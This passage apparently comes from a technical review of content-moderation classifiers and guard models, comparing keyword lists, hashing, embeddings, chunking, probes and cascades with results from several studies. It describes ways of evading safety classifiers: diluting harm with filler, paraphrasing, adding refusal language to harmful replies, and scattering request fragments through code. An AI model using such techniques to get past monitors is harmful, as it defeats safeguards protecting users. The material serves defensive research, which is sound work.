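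Giakoumoglou and colleagues count mild images in two ways, first as unsafe and then as safe, and call both "conservative". The first is cautious about missing harm, while the second is cautious about labelling harmless images as unsafe.

Their annotators' ratings suggest that the dispute is partly about the labels themselves. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Agreement was lowest for the types of harm with the largest share of mild images:

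| Type of harm | Agreement (kappa) | Mild images as a share of all unsafe images |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.85 | 16% |
| Sexual content | 0.85 | 31% |
| Self-harm | 0.80 | 35% |
| Stereotypes | 0.62 | 38% |
| Hate speech | 0.61 | 57% |

Five categories are too few to establish a general pattern, and hate speech may be harder to judge for other reasons, such as coded symbols. Each image's final label was the average of its ratings. If two annotators rated an image safe and two rated it moderate, its label would be mild, although nobody chose that level. A classifier that labelled the image safe would agree with half of the annotators. All eight annotators had a Greek cultural background, so a more varied group might have disagreed more.

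A platform could decide for itself how to treat mild items by writing a policy and giving it to a language model. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works. They gave 13 language models a policy that treated neutral mentions of a harmful topic as safe, then changed the policy in two ways. One version made any mention of a harmful topic unsafe, even a question about where to find help for self-harm. The other made all mentions of self-harm safe and all mentions of sexual content unsafe.

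On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the models changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, but following the new policies would have required changing over 15%. They were about as accurate with no policy as with the original one, which suggests they relied mainly on ideas of safety from their training. Most of the models could follow an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, so a general inability to follow instructions doesn't explain the result.

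The models made more than twice as many of the required changes, though still not all of them, when Alloula and colleagues asked for class 1 or class 2 instead of "safe" or "unsafe" and removed any reference to safety. The new policies mostly concerned neutral mentions and whole topics, not mild insults or threats, so the size of the effect could differ for mild harm. But an operator who rewrites a policy to include or exclude mild items can't assume that the model's verdicts will follow it.

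## How does matching on meaning differ from matching on fixed features?

A keyword list misses the forum reply about the back door because of its wording, while a guard model may miss it because of the filler around it. Comparing four common methods on one example makes this difference easier to see.

An open threat might read "I'll come round on Friday and break your arms". A tester can make it harder to detect by adding filler or by rewording it as "you won't be holding anything after Friday". To check for false alarms, the tester can use a harmless reply that contains the same phrase, such as "try that overhead kick and you'll break your arms".

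### Keyword lists

Software that uses a keyword list looks for exact matches, usually after converting the text to lower case. If the list contains "break your arms", it flags the open threat, misses the reworded one and wrongly flags the warning about the overhead kick.

Filler can't remove a match, so the list catches the open threat in a thread of 200 words or 200,000. But filler can add matches, because a listed phrase is more likely to turn up innocently in a longer text. Suppose listed phrases appear in harmless text once every 20,000 words on average, independently of one another. The false alarm rate then depends on the length of the item and on how many matches the platform requires:

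| Length of benign item (words) | False alarm rate, one match required | False alarm rate, two matches required |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 20,000 | 63% | 26% |

Requiring two matches almost eliminates false alarms on short items, but the software then misses any threat that contains only one listed phrase. A keyword list can find a threat whatever share of the item is harmful, but the platform would have to require more matches in longer items to keep the false alarm rate steady.

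### Hashes of known material

A hash function turns a text or file of any size into a short code. A platform stores the codes of material that people have already judged harmful, computes the code of each new item and looks for an identical one. With an ordinary cryptographic hash, this method almost never flags an unrelated item, but changing a single character of a known document produces a completely different code and prevents a match.

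The software can find a known passage inside a longer text by hashing every run of, say, eight consecutive words. A 40-word passage contains 33 such runs, and filler before or after it leaves them all intact. Changing one word in the middle breaks eight runs and leaves 25, still plenty for a match, but a full rewording leaves none. Perceptual hashes give similar codes to similar images, so a match can survive resizing or compression.

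Hashing finds only material that someone has already identified. It suits content that people copy unchanged, such as a manifesto or a known illegal image, but it can't detect a new threat written for one person. It also doesn't distinguish between reasons for copying, so a paragraph of the manifesto produces the same codes whether a newspaper is quoting it or someone is spreading the manifesto.

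### Similarity of text embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A platform can store the vectors of known harmful examples and flag any item whose vector is close enough to one of them. The usual measure of closeness between vectors a and b is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

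The cosine similarity of two texts' vectors is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, which roughly corresponds to unrelated meanings. A reworded threat can match a stored example even if the two have no words in common.

Filler causes more trouble because one vector represents the whole text. As a simple model, suppose that a long text's vector is the average of the vectors of its parts, that each part's vector has length 1, and that the filler vectors all point in one direction, at right angles to the threat's vector. If s is the harmful share of the text, the similarity between the text and the threat is s / √(s² + (1 − s)²).

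| Harmful share | Similarity to the stored threat |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.71 |
| 25% | 0.32 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 2% | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the platform would catch the threat only if it made up about half of the text. Real embedding models don't simply average their input, so the exact numbers will differ, but the problem is much the same as for the averaging probe.

Embeddings should handle the advice about the overhead kick better than a keyword list, because football advice and a threat have different subjects. They are less useful when both texts are about the same subject. A woman who writes "he said he'd come round on Friday and break my arms" is reporting a threat, not making one, but her message may be closer to the stored example than the reworded threat is.

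### Guard models

A guard model also responds to meaning, but it learns a boundary between harmful and harmless text instead of measuring the distance to stored examples. It can use the surrounding words to detect that the woman is reporting a threat. It may also recognise "you won't be holding anything after Friday" even if its training data contained nothing similar. Chen and colleagues' results showed that filler is its main weakness.

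The table gives the result to expect from each method, though individual systems will vary.

| Method | Threat in a much longer thread | Threat reworded | Alarming phrase used innocently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Caught | Missed if no listed phrase remains | False alarm |
| Hash of the whole text | Missed | Missed | Passed |
| Hashes of short runs of words | Caught if already known | Missed | Passed, unless it quotes known material |
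| Embedding of the whole text | Missed | Often caught | False alarm if the subject is similar |
| Guard model | Often missed | Often caught | Often passed |

The main contrast is between keyword matching (first row), which works despite any amount of filler but fails when the text is reworded, and judging the whole text (last row), which can handle rewording but may miss a small passage.

A hash of a whole text matches a fixed feature, but adding a single word defeats it. A keyword list still works when filler is added because it checks each place in the text separately. A classifier that judged meaning one passage at a time could have the same advantage. A designer therefore has to decide separately what to match and how much text to judge at once.

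### A blocklist followed by a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filtered training data with a keyword list and a classifier. They wanted to train language models that lacked certain dangerous knowledge of biology, so they removed documents on that subject before training. The main training set had about 410 million documents, so they first used a keyword blocklist, which takes little compute, to decide which documents the classifier should check.

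The blocklist contains 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from 15,231 papers on the dangerous subject. It includes only terms that were more common in those papers than in other biology papers, though some are as broad as "bioinformatics".

The blocklist sends a document to the classifier if it contains at least two listed terms. The classifier reads the document in chunks and estimates the probability that each chunk is on the dangerous subject. If any chunk scores above 1.05%, the filter removes the whole document. The threshold is very low because the team preferred removing harmless documents to missing dangerous ones. The blocklist flagged 8.4% of the main training set, or about 35 million documents, and the classifier only had to read those. Building and running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

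O’Brien and colleagues measured the blocklist's errors on two sets of labelled documents:

| Test documents | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers and rewritten versions of papers | 98.0% | 58.3% |
| The same, plus about 7,700 web documents | 98.2% | 44.0% |

These figures imply that the blocklist flagged more than half of the harmless documents in the first set. Most of those were about ordinary biology, which is the hardest case for a list of biology terms. False alarms must be much rarer on general web text, since the blocklist flagged only 8.4% of the main training set in total.

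The test in the second row can't measure how many dangerous web documents the blocklist misses, because the team chose the added web documents from those the blocklist had already flagged. That selection accounts for the whole change in both figures.

The first row gives some evidence about rewording. About three-quarters of its dangerous documents were versions that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles. Overall recall was 98%, so the blocklist must have caught at least 97% of these. The rewritten versions probably kept many of the technical terms, which are hard to avoid when explaining a technical subject. Threats need no special vocabulary, so a keyword list for them is unlikely to do as well.

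The classifier was meant to reduce false alarms. In a smaller, more scientific dataset used for the last stage of training, the blocklist alone removed 9.4% of documents, while the blocklist and classifier together removed 5.0%, so the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents it received.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on the filtered data and tested them with questions about the dangerous subject. Average accuracy was 39.7% without a filter, 29.9% with the blocklist alone and 30.5% with both stages. The models therefore seem to have learned little about the subject from the documents that the classifier cleared. This is only indirect evidence of the classifier's recall, because a few dangerous documents among hundreds of millions might not change a model's scores.

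A filter that removes a document only if both stages flag it can't have higher recall than either stage. For example, if a blocklist catches 98% of dangerous documents and a classifier flags 95% of those, together they catch 93%. The classifier can't correct the blocklist's misses, because the blocklist only passes on documents with at least two listed terms.

### Explicit and implied hate

Researchers built several datasets around 2021 and 2022 to test classifiers on harm without obvious keywords. One is Latent Hatred, the collection of tweets mentioned earlier. ToxiGen contains statements about minority groups that were generated by a language model, and most of them have no slurs. HateCheck consists of short sentences that each test one feature of language, such as harmless swearing. The datasets are old for the field, but recent experiments still rely on them.

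Ghorbanpour and Fraser used the Latent Hatred dataset to compare explicit and implicit hate. The table gives results for single sentences, half of them hateful and half harmless. The false alarm rates are derived from their other figures and are the same for both types of hate.

| Model | Recall, explicit hate | Recall, implicit hate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | 96% | 88% | 60% |
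| Qwen-2.5 | 89% | 69% | 30% |
| Mistral | 98% | 89% | 59% |

LLaMA-3 and Mistral seem to handle implicit hate much better than Qwen-2.5, but they flag well over half of the harmless sentences.

When measured by d′, which accounts for false alarms, however, all three models are worse at separating implicit hate from harmless text than explicit hate, and by broadly similar amounts. The gap in d′ is about 0.6 for LLaMA-3, 0.7 for Qwen-2.5 and 0.8 for Mistral.

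Explicit harm was easier to detect than implied harm in single sentences, and also in 1,500-token prompts in which a quarter of the text was harmful.

### Swearing as a cue for hate

A model that relies on alarming words should miss hate that contains no swearing and flag swearing that contains no hate. Ye, Song and colleagues tested for both errors in *Profanity as a cue*, a Japanese conference paper published in March 2026 without peer review. They took sentences from HateCheck and changed only the swearing, by masking a swear word or adding one at the end.

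They tested four general-purpose language models, Google's toxicity classifier Perspective API, and the guard model Llama Guard 3. Each system had to decide whether each sentence was hateful, regardless of whether it was offensive.

| Original sentence | Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful, with swearing | Mask a swear word | Fell for every model |
| Harmless, with swearing | Mask a swear word | Rose sharply, often to nearly 100% |
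| Hateful, without swearing | Add a swear word | Little change for the language models |
| Harmless, without swearing | Add a swear word | Fell sharply across the models |

The last row is the strongest evidence. Adding a general swear word to a harmless sentence doesn't make it hateful, yet the models often changed their classification. The third row can't reveal this mistake because its sentences are already hateful, so a shift towards "hateful" still gives the right answer.

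The first row is harder to interpret because, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, masking a swear word can also remove some of the hate, so a changed verdict may be correct. When they instead replaced the word with a label that marked it as profanity, accuracy on hateful sentences fell much less than with masking. The models therefore seem to respond more to the presence of swearing than to the particular word, which a keyword list could not do.

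Larger models were more easily misled by swear words added to harmless sentences. Asking the models to reason first helped some of the larger ones, but often made the smaller ones worse. Llama Guard 3 was the most robust overall, so training for moderation may make models rely less on swearing. One table in the paper appears to mislabel the groups of HateCheck sentences, for instance by listing harmless swearing as hateful. This is probably a misprint, since the results would make little sense if the team had sorted the data that way.

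### Hidden intent and severity

Implicit hate may be milder than explicit hate as well as less open. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) separated severity from openness in a benchmark of 3,801 requests, each combining an image with text. It tested whether 17 models that accept both images and text would give harmful answers. This measured the models' own behaviour rather than a classifier's, but the same design would work for a classifier.

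The text of a request has three levels of concealment. At the lowest level, it states the harmful aim openly. At the middle level, a description replaces each key term. In a harmless example from Shi and colleagues, "strawberry milkshake" becomes a creamy, milk-flavoured drink with the aroma of a red fruit. At the highest level, the text is harmful only in combination with the image. The images also have three levels.

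Severity has a separate score from 0 to 10. A language model scored the openly worded version of each request, and the more indirect versions kept that score. Because rewording a request couldn't change its severity score, a tester can compare open and hidden versions of equally serious requests. The automatic severity labels matched human annotators' labels 94% of the time.

The models generally refused less often as the text became more indirect, especially when the image was also less explicit. Harmful answers were most common for low-severity requests, at 30.6%, compared with 23.2% at medium severity, where the possible harm was irreversible, and 23.7% at high severity, where it was lethal. The mix of subjects may partly explain this pattern, because the rate of harmful answers also varied by subject and reached 36.8% for economic harm.

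A refusal rate can fall because the model failed to interpret the requests, and not only because the hidden wording disguised them. When the text was most indirect, the share of relevant answers fell from 93% to 51% as the image became harder to interpret. In many of those cases, the model probably hadn't interpreted the request well enough to help or refuse. A classifier that checked text and images separately would also miss the most hidden requests, since neither part is harmful alone.

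### Does a paraphrase change the verdict?

If a guard model classifies text by its meaning, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning should get the same verdict. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested this on six guard models. A language model responded to prompts from ToxiGen, wrote several paraphrases of each response, and discarded any it judged to have changed the meaning.

Each guard model gave every version a probability of being safe, with 0.5 as the threshold. Pinneri and Louizos grouped the original responses by score and counted how often at least one paraphrase received the opposite label.

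| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0–0.25) | Uncertain | Confidently safe (0.75–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.8% |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.1% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.6% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.5% |

Changes in the uncertain group are unsurprising, because a small shift in score can move a response across the threshold. More worryingly, at least a third of the responses that a guard model classified as unsafe with high confidence had a paraphrase that it classified as safe (first column).

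These rates overstate how often a single paraphrase changes a verdict. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 10% chance of changing the verdict, at least one would change it 65% of the time. The confidently unsafe groups may also be very small, since 35.71%, for example, could be 5 out of 14 responses.

A changed verdict also doesn't show which version the guard model got wrong. The responses had no human labels, so some of those first called unsafe may have been harmless. Some paraphrases may also differ in meaning. In an example from Pinneri and Louizos, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scores 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scores 0.41. Both are harmless refusals, so the low score is a mistake, but only the second implies that the user asked for something unsafe.

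### Training for consistent verdicts

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. The method needs no human labels. It calculates a target from the guard model's own scores for the set and penalises the average distance from that target:

loss = (|p₁ − t| + |p₂ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the safety scores of the n versions and t is the target. The choice of target matters because a guard model could be consistent simply by labelling everything safe.

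Suppose five versions of a response score 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.90 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.53, so training the guard model towards that mean would push it to call all five safe, although it first called three of them unsafe. The researchers' method instead checks whether the scores are skewed. Here, the upper scores are much more spread out than the lower ones, so the method uses the 25th percentile, 0.25, as the target. It uses the 75th percentile when the skew is in the other direction, and the 40th, which leans slightly towards "unsafe", when there is little skew.

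In the experiments, using the mean nearly eliminated changed verdicts, but it pushed scores towards "safe" and slightly reduced accuracy on BeaverTails, a separate dataset with human labels. The skew-based target did better:

| Guard model | Changed verdicts, before | Changed verdicts, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 45% | 25% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
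| Granite Guardian, 8B | 28% | 9% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 30% | 16% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 51% | 18% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 28% | 15% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 35% | 7% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

The rate of changed verdicts here weights the three groups equally, whatever their sizes, so it isn't the rate an operator would see. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3 points for five of the six guard models. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since both versions of ShieldGemma became much more consistent but were still right only about half the time.

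The evidence that the training generalises is weaker than Pinneri and Louizos claim. They tested the guard models on styles absent from training, including legal language and pirate talk. For the larger Llama Guard 3, changed verdicts fell from 58% to 37% in the confidently unsafe group but rose from 6% to 10% in the confidently safe group. For the larger Granite Guardian, they fell from 20% to 17% in the unsafe group but rose from 19% to 27% in the safe group. The training may therefore have taught these models to ignore particular kinds of rewording more than to judge meaning.

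### When refusals always carry a "safe" label

Guard models can also learn shortcuts from patterns in their training labels. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets for training guard models, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. Both contain responses to harmful prompts, with separate labels for whether each response is a refusal and whether it is harmful.

In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.6%) are labeled "harmful". This is probably because developers of such datasets often get safe responses from models that tend to refuse and harmful ones from models without safety training, so responses that contain both a refusal and harmful content are rare.

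A guard model trained on this data could learn that refusal language means "safe". That rule is right for every refusal of a harmful prompt in WildGuardMix and for more than 99% of those in GR-Train, so training would rarely correct it. But the rule is wrong for a response that contains both refusal language and harmful content. Feng and colleagues found that this learned association can lead guard models to label a response safe even though its harmful content is unchanged, including some models whose training data is not public.

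Dilution doesn't explain this failure, because a little refusal language barely changes the proportion of the response that is harmful. Unrelated text had much less effect than refusal language on the guard models trained on the two datasets. Those models were responding to a kind of meaning, since they detected refusal language, but they treated it as evidence about the rest of the response.

Two guard models trained on data from another dataset, Aegis2, were much less affected. Aegis2's developers had added 5,200 safe responses that handle harmful prompts in more varied ways, for example by explaining the danger or offering a safer alternative. The comparison fits Feng and colleagues' explanation but doesn't prove it, because the guard models also differ in their underlying language models and other parts of their training.

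## What improves detection of small amounts, and at what cost in false alarms?

Most remedies for dilution either judge small parts of a text separately or let the most suspicious part determine the classification. Both approaches reduce the effect of filler on detection, but they also give harmless text more chances to trigger a false alarm.

### Chunking and its arithmetic

With chunking, a platform flags the whole item if the classifier flags any of its pieces. The 40-word threat is 2% of the 2,000-word football thread but 16% of a 256-word piece. It is still 16% of a piece if the thread grows to 20,000 words.

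As with a keyword list, though, a longer thread gives more chances for a false alarm. If every piece has the same false alarm rate p and the errors are independent, the false alarm rate for an item of N pieces is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Pieces | False alarm rate per item, p = 1% | False alarm rate per item, p = 0.1% | p needed for 1% per item | Recall at that p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 75% |
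| 8 | 8% | 0.8% | 0.13% | 49% |
| 32 | 28% | 3% | 0.03% | 34% |
| 128 | 72% | 12% | 0.008% | 22% |
| 512 | 99% | 40% | 0.002% | 13% |

The last column assumes the classifier has a d′ of 3 on single pieces, with equal spreads. To keep the false-alarm rate per item at 1%, the platform needs a stricter threshold for each piece as the number of pieces grows, and recall falls from 75% with one piece to 22% with 128. That is a large loss, but the averaging probe described earlier would miss nearly every threat at that dilution.

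Real errors aren't independent, because a classifier that gets one page of a text wrong tends to get the next page wrong too. Suppose 5% of benign items are crime stories in which each piece has a 20% false alarm rate, and no other item causes an alarm. The average rate per piece is 1%, as in the second column, but only 5% of items with 128 pieces cause a false alarm, rather than the 72% expected if errors were independent. But the platform would flag nearly every long crime story.

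### Harm that spans two pieces

Dividing a text into pieces can cut a harmful passage in two. If the boundaries fall at random, a 40-word threat has about a 15% chance of being split with 256-word pieces and about a 61% chance with 64-word pieces. Overlapping the pieces prevents this for short passages. If a new 256-word piece starts every 128 words, any passage of up to 128 words fits whole into at least one piece, but the classifier has to process about twice as many pieces.

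Overlap doesn't help when the parts of a threat are far apart. For example, a man could make two innocent-looking remarks 1,000 words apart, one that a woman's husband works late on Fridays and the other that her back door never locks.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on Anthropic's models in which people scattered fragments of a harmful request through harmless text, such as a body of code, and asked the model to reassemble them. Anthropic responded by replacing its separate classifiers for prompts and replies with one that reads the reply together with the prompt, which is the opposite of chunking.

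People paid to attack the older system found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, compared with 2 in 226,000 for the new one. The rate fell by about half, but that could easily be luck, because the older rate would have produced only about four in 226,000 attempts.

### Chunking and attention sharpening in LongGuard

Chen and colleagues tested chunking on six of their guard models, splitting the text into non-overlapping pieces of 64 to 512 words. They also tested attention sharpening, which changes the guard model instead of the text. In the attention heads that most consistently give more weight to harmful passages, it divides every raw attention score by a number τ below 1 before the softmax.

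Setting τ = 0.5 doubles the gap between harmful and filler tokens from 3 to 6. By the softmax formula, this raises the attention mass on 50 harmful tokens in a 32,000-token item from 3% to 39%. Sharpening can be applied without knowing where the harmful passage is, but it also increases attention to any harmless words those heads favour. It needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on a closed commercial service.

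The researchers chose the settings for each guard model based on input length and whether the item was a prompt or a response. They used 70% of their main dataset to choose the settings and the rest for testing. The guard model first classified the whole item, and the remedy ran only if the verdict was not "unsafe".

Four other test sets supplied longer attacks and longer model responses. Averaged over all five sets, chunking raised the score by 21.8 points and sharpening by 12.6, but the gains differed greatly between guard models:

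| Guard model | Gain from chunking | Gain from sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 40.0 | 26.8 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 40.0 | 28.1 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 26.4 | 11.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 22.7 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| PolyGuard-7B | −0.1 | 1.3 |

Chunking barely helped the two guard models that already handled long inputs best. YuFeng-XGuard's gain came mostly from one set of attacks, on which the unmodified model gave an unreadable answer 88% of the time. On those attacks, chunking helped more by fixing the answer format than by countering dilution.

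Chunking raises F1 for harmful items by an average of 22.1 points on the three sets that also contain benign items, so indiscriminate flagging doesn't explain the gain. The other two sets contain only attacks and are scored on recall, so a guard model that flagged everything would get full marks on them.

One fixed chunking setting raised the average score from 61.8 to 82.2. The full selection procedure, which chooses settings by the length and type of item, raised it only slightly further, to 83.6.

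### What the gains cost

Both remedies increased false alarms on the test portion of the main dataset. The recall and d′ figures below are approximate because they come from averages over the six guard models.

| Method | F1, harmful | Recall | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 64.9 | 53% | 16.9% | 1.0 |
| Chunking | 82.0 | 84% | 29.4% | 1.5 |
| Sharpening | 76.4 | 71% | 21.9% | 1.3 |

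The rise in d′ suggests that both methods help guard models distinguish harmful items from benign ones, rather than just making them flag more. However, F1 is not very sensitive to false alarms here, because 58% of the items in this dataset are harmful. With so few benign items, even a false alarm rate of 29% lowers precision only slightly.

Both remedies also require more tokens than one ordinary reading. Chunking required 1.4 times as many for 256-word items and 2.9 times as many for 32,768-word items. Sharpening required 1.5 to 1.8 times as many.

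The false alarm rate from chunking rose steadily with the number of pieces. With 256-word pieces, and without the selection procedure, the six guard models averaged:

| Item length (words) | Pieces | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 14% |
| 1,024 | 4 | 21% |
| 4,096 | 16 | 28% |
| 16,384 | 64 | 39% |
| 32,768 | 128 | 45% |

With 64-word pieces, the longest items had 512 pieces and a false alarm rate of 75%.

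If every piece had the 14% false-alarm rate of a one-piece item and errors were independent, a 16-piece item would have a rate of 91%, not the observed 28%. The observed rate is lower partly because most pieces contain only Wikipedia text, which is less likely to cause an alarm than the benign benchmark passages. Errors probably also cluster in particular items and guard models.

Some of the recall from chunking may be accidental. The false alarm rate rose from 14% on the shortest items to 45% on the longest, so filler alone seems to trigger an alarm in about 36% of long items that would otherwise pass. If filler has the same effect in harmful items, a guard model would still flag about a third of the long ones whose threat it missed. These flags count as successes in the test, but a reviewer who looked only at the flagged piece would find nothing wrong.

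### Filler that guard models had already approved

These false alarm rates may still be too low, because Chen and colleagues used guard models to screen the filler. They cut Wikipedia articles into extracts of up to 2,048 characters (roughly 340 words) and discarded any that a screening model flagged as an unsafe prompt or response. The chunks later given to the guard models were similar in size and consisted mostly of text that had already passed this check.

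The screening models came from the same list as the tested ones, but the paper doesn't name them. If a tested guard model helped with the screening, the filler would contain few extracts that the model wrongly flags. Splitting the text at different points could still produce false alarms, as could guard models that weren't used in the screening. A platform's ordinary posts aren't screened this way, so it should expect more false alarms than the table shows.

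Chunking also improved F1 by 24 points when the filler was conversation, 12 points when it was source code and 17 points when it was Chinese Wikipedia text. This is good evidence that the benefit isn't specific to English encyclopedia articles. Chen and colleagues don't report separate false alarm rates for these tests, so the results don't show how much the screening matters.

### Letting the strongest tokens decide

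Probes can avoid dilution without cutting up the text, because they already compute a score for each token. Kramár and colleagues compared several ways of combining these scores. In the formulas below, v_j is the score of token j, and a_j is a positive weight that the probe computes from that token's activations:

mean = (v_1 + … + v_n) / n

attention = (a_1·v_1 + … + a_n·v_n) / (a_1 + … + a_n)

maximum = the largest v_j

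rolling window = the largest attention average over any 10 consecutive tokens

The more complex designs compute several such results with different learned weights, then add them up. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, describes another method, which takes the highest value of the moving average m_j = 0.5·v_j + 0.5·m_(j−1).

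This example uses the token scores from the earlier averaging example, 4 for harmful tokens and −2 for benign ones, with a threshold of 0 and equal weights. One 10,000-token item contains a run of 100 harmful tokens. Another is harmless but has one stray token with a score of 5.

| Method | Harmful item | Benign item with a stray token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.94 | −2.00 |
| Maximum | 4 | 5 |
| Moving average | 4 | 1.5 |
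| Rolling window | 4 | −1.3 |

Only the rolling window classifies both items correctly. The mean misses the threat, and the maximum and the moving average both produce a false alarm because of one odd token.

The results on long prompts, from probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short ones only, follow the same pattern.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
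| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum, with twice as many sets of weights | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Taking the maximum over tokens has the same weakness as chunking, except that an error can occur at every token instead of every piece. Its false alarm rate also varied widely with the design. A probe trained with attention weights and switched to the maximum only for testing flagged 44% of the long benign prompts.

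The rolling window's false-alarm rate of 1.2% is based on 10 false alarms in 812 prompts, so the true rate could be 2%. The rate also depends on how the team weighted missed attacks against false alarms when setting the threshold. When they gave missed attacks one-fifth as much weight, the same design flagged 0.4% of long benign prompts but missed 10% of long attacks.

Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as the rolling window, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Activations from long prompts take up so much memory that the team had to load the data in parts.

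The rolling window solves the length problem but little else. The same probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. This fits the distinction between sparse and disguised harm, since finding the right ten tokens doesn't help if they look harmless.

### Cascades

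A cascade runs a classifier that needs little compute on every item, and one that needs more compute only on the items that need a closer look. In Kramár and colleagues' version, the first classifier is a probe with two thresholds. It passes prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. A prompted language model decides the cases in between.

The best cascade, which combined the rolling-window probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone. The share of prompts sent to Flash is 8% in a figure caption but about 3% in an appendix, for what appears to be the same setting. The error bars are wide, and the researchers chose the best thresholds using the test data, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the cost saving.

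A simpler cascade flags an item only if both stages flag it, like the blocklist and classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used. If the two stages' errors are independent, recall and false alarm rates both multiply:

| Classifier | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap first stage | 98% | 5% |
| Expensive second stage | 90% | 0.5% |
| Both together | 88% | 0.025% |

The cascade's recall is 2 points lower than that of the second stage alone, but it produces one-twentieth as many false alarms. The benefit would be smaller if the stages tended to err on the same inputs. In their earlier study, Cunningham and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its stronger stage alone, and attributed this to uncorrelated errors.

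They calculate total compute as the compute for the first stage plus f times the compute for the second, where f is the fraction of harmless items that reach the second stage. They leave harmful items out of the formula because they assume these are a negligible share of traffic. In the example, f is 5%, so nearly all of the saving comes from harmless items that never reach the more compute-intensive second stage.

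As with that blocklist, the second stage can't correct the first stage's misses, so an attacker only has to get past the low-compute first classifier. To catch diluted harm, the first stage therefore has to detect short harmful passages reliably, and a mean probe would be a poor choice for that stage.

The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a probe followed by a fine-tuned language model, and combines their scores for the final decision. In a month-long trial on real traffic, starting in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the language model and the system flagged 0.05%. The system added about one-fortieth as much computation as the single classifier that reads prompts and replies together.

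The paper compares the production system's 0.05% with 0.38% for an earlier published system. Its table shows a smaller drop, from 0.073% for the team's version of the old design. The two designs just before the production system flagged slightly less traffic than it did, at 0.038% for the single classifier and 0.036% for a cascade without probes. Attackers found one serious weakness in the production system in about 198,000 attempts. This was the lowest rate of the four systems, but a rate based on one case is very uncertain.

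### Training a probe to find the harmful part

Developers usually know whether a whole exchange is harmful, but not which tokens make it so. A probe trained to give every token in a harmful exchange a high score learns to flag harmless openings. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* addresses this by changing how much each token counts in training.

They first average the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token has little effect. They then calculate the usual training loss at each position and weight it by:

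w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / [sum of exp(z / τ) over all positions]

Here z_t is the averaged score at position t, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate (the team used 1). Suppose a harmful exchange has averaged scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions. The weights are about 0.1%, 0.1% and 99.8%. The loss is 0.06, compared with 2.7 if all positions counted equally, so scoring the harmless opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss.

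The same weights help reduce false alarms. A score of 3 anywhere in a harmless exchange gets nearly all the weight and produces a large loss, so training lowers that score.

In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers, the averaging and the weighting together let fewer attacks through than either did alone. The probe missed about 1.4% of successful attacks at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The test did not vary how much of each exchange was harmful, so it supports the training method in general more than its use on very small passages.

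### Streaming monitors

A streaming monitor judges a model's response as the model writes it, and can stop the response partway through. Like chunking, it creates repeated chances for a false alarm, because it makes a new judgement at every token.

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues measured the effect with a 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge whole responses. They then trained a monitor of the same size on labels for both individual tokens and whole responses.

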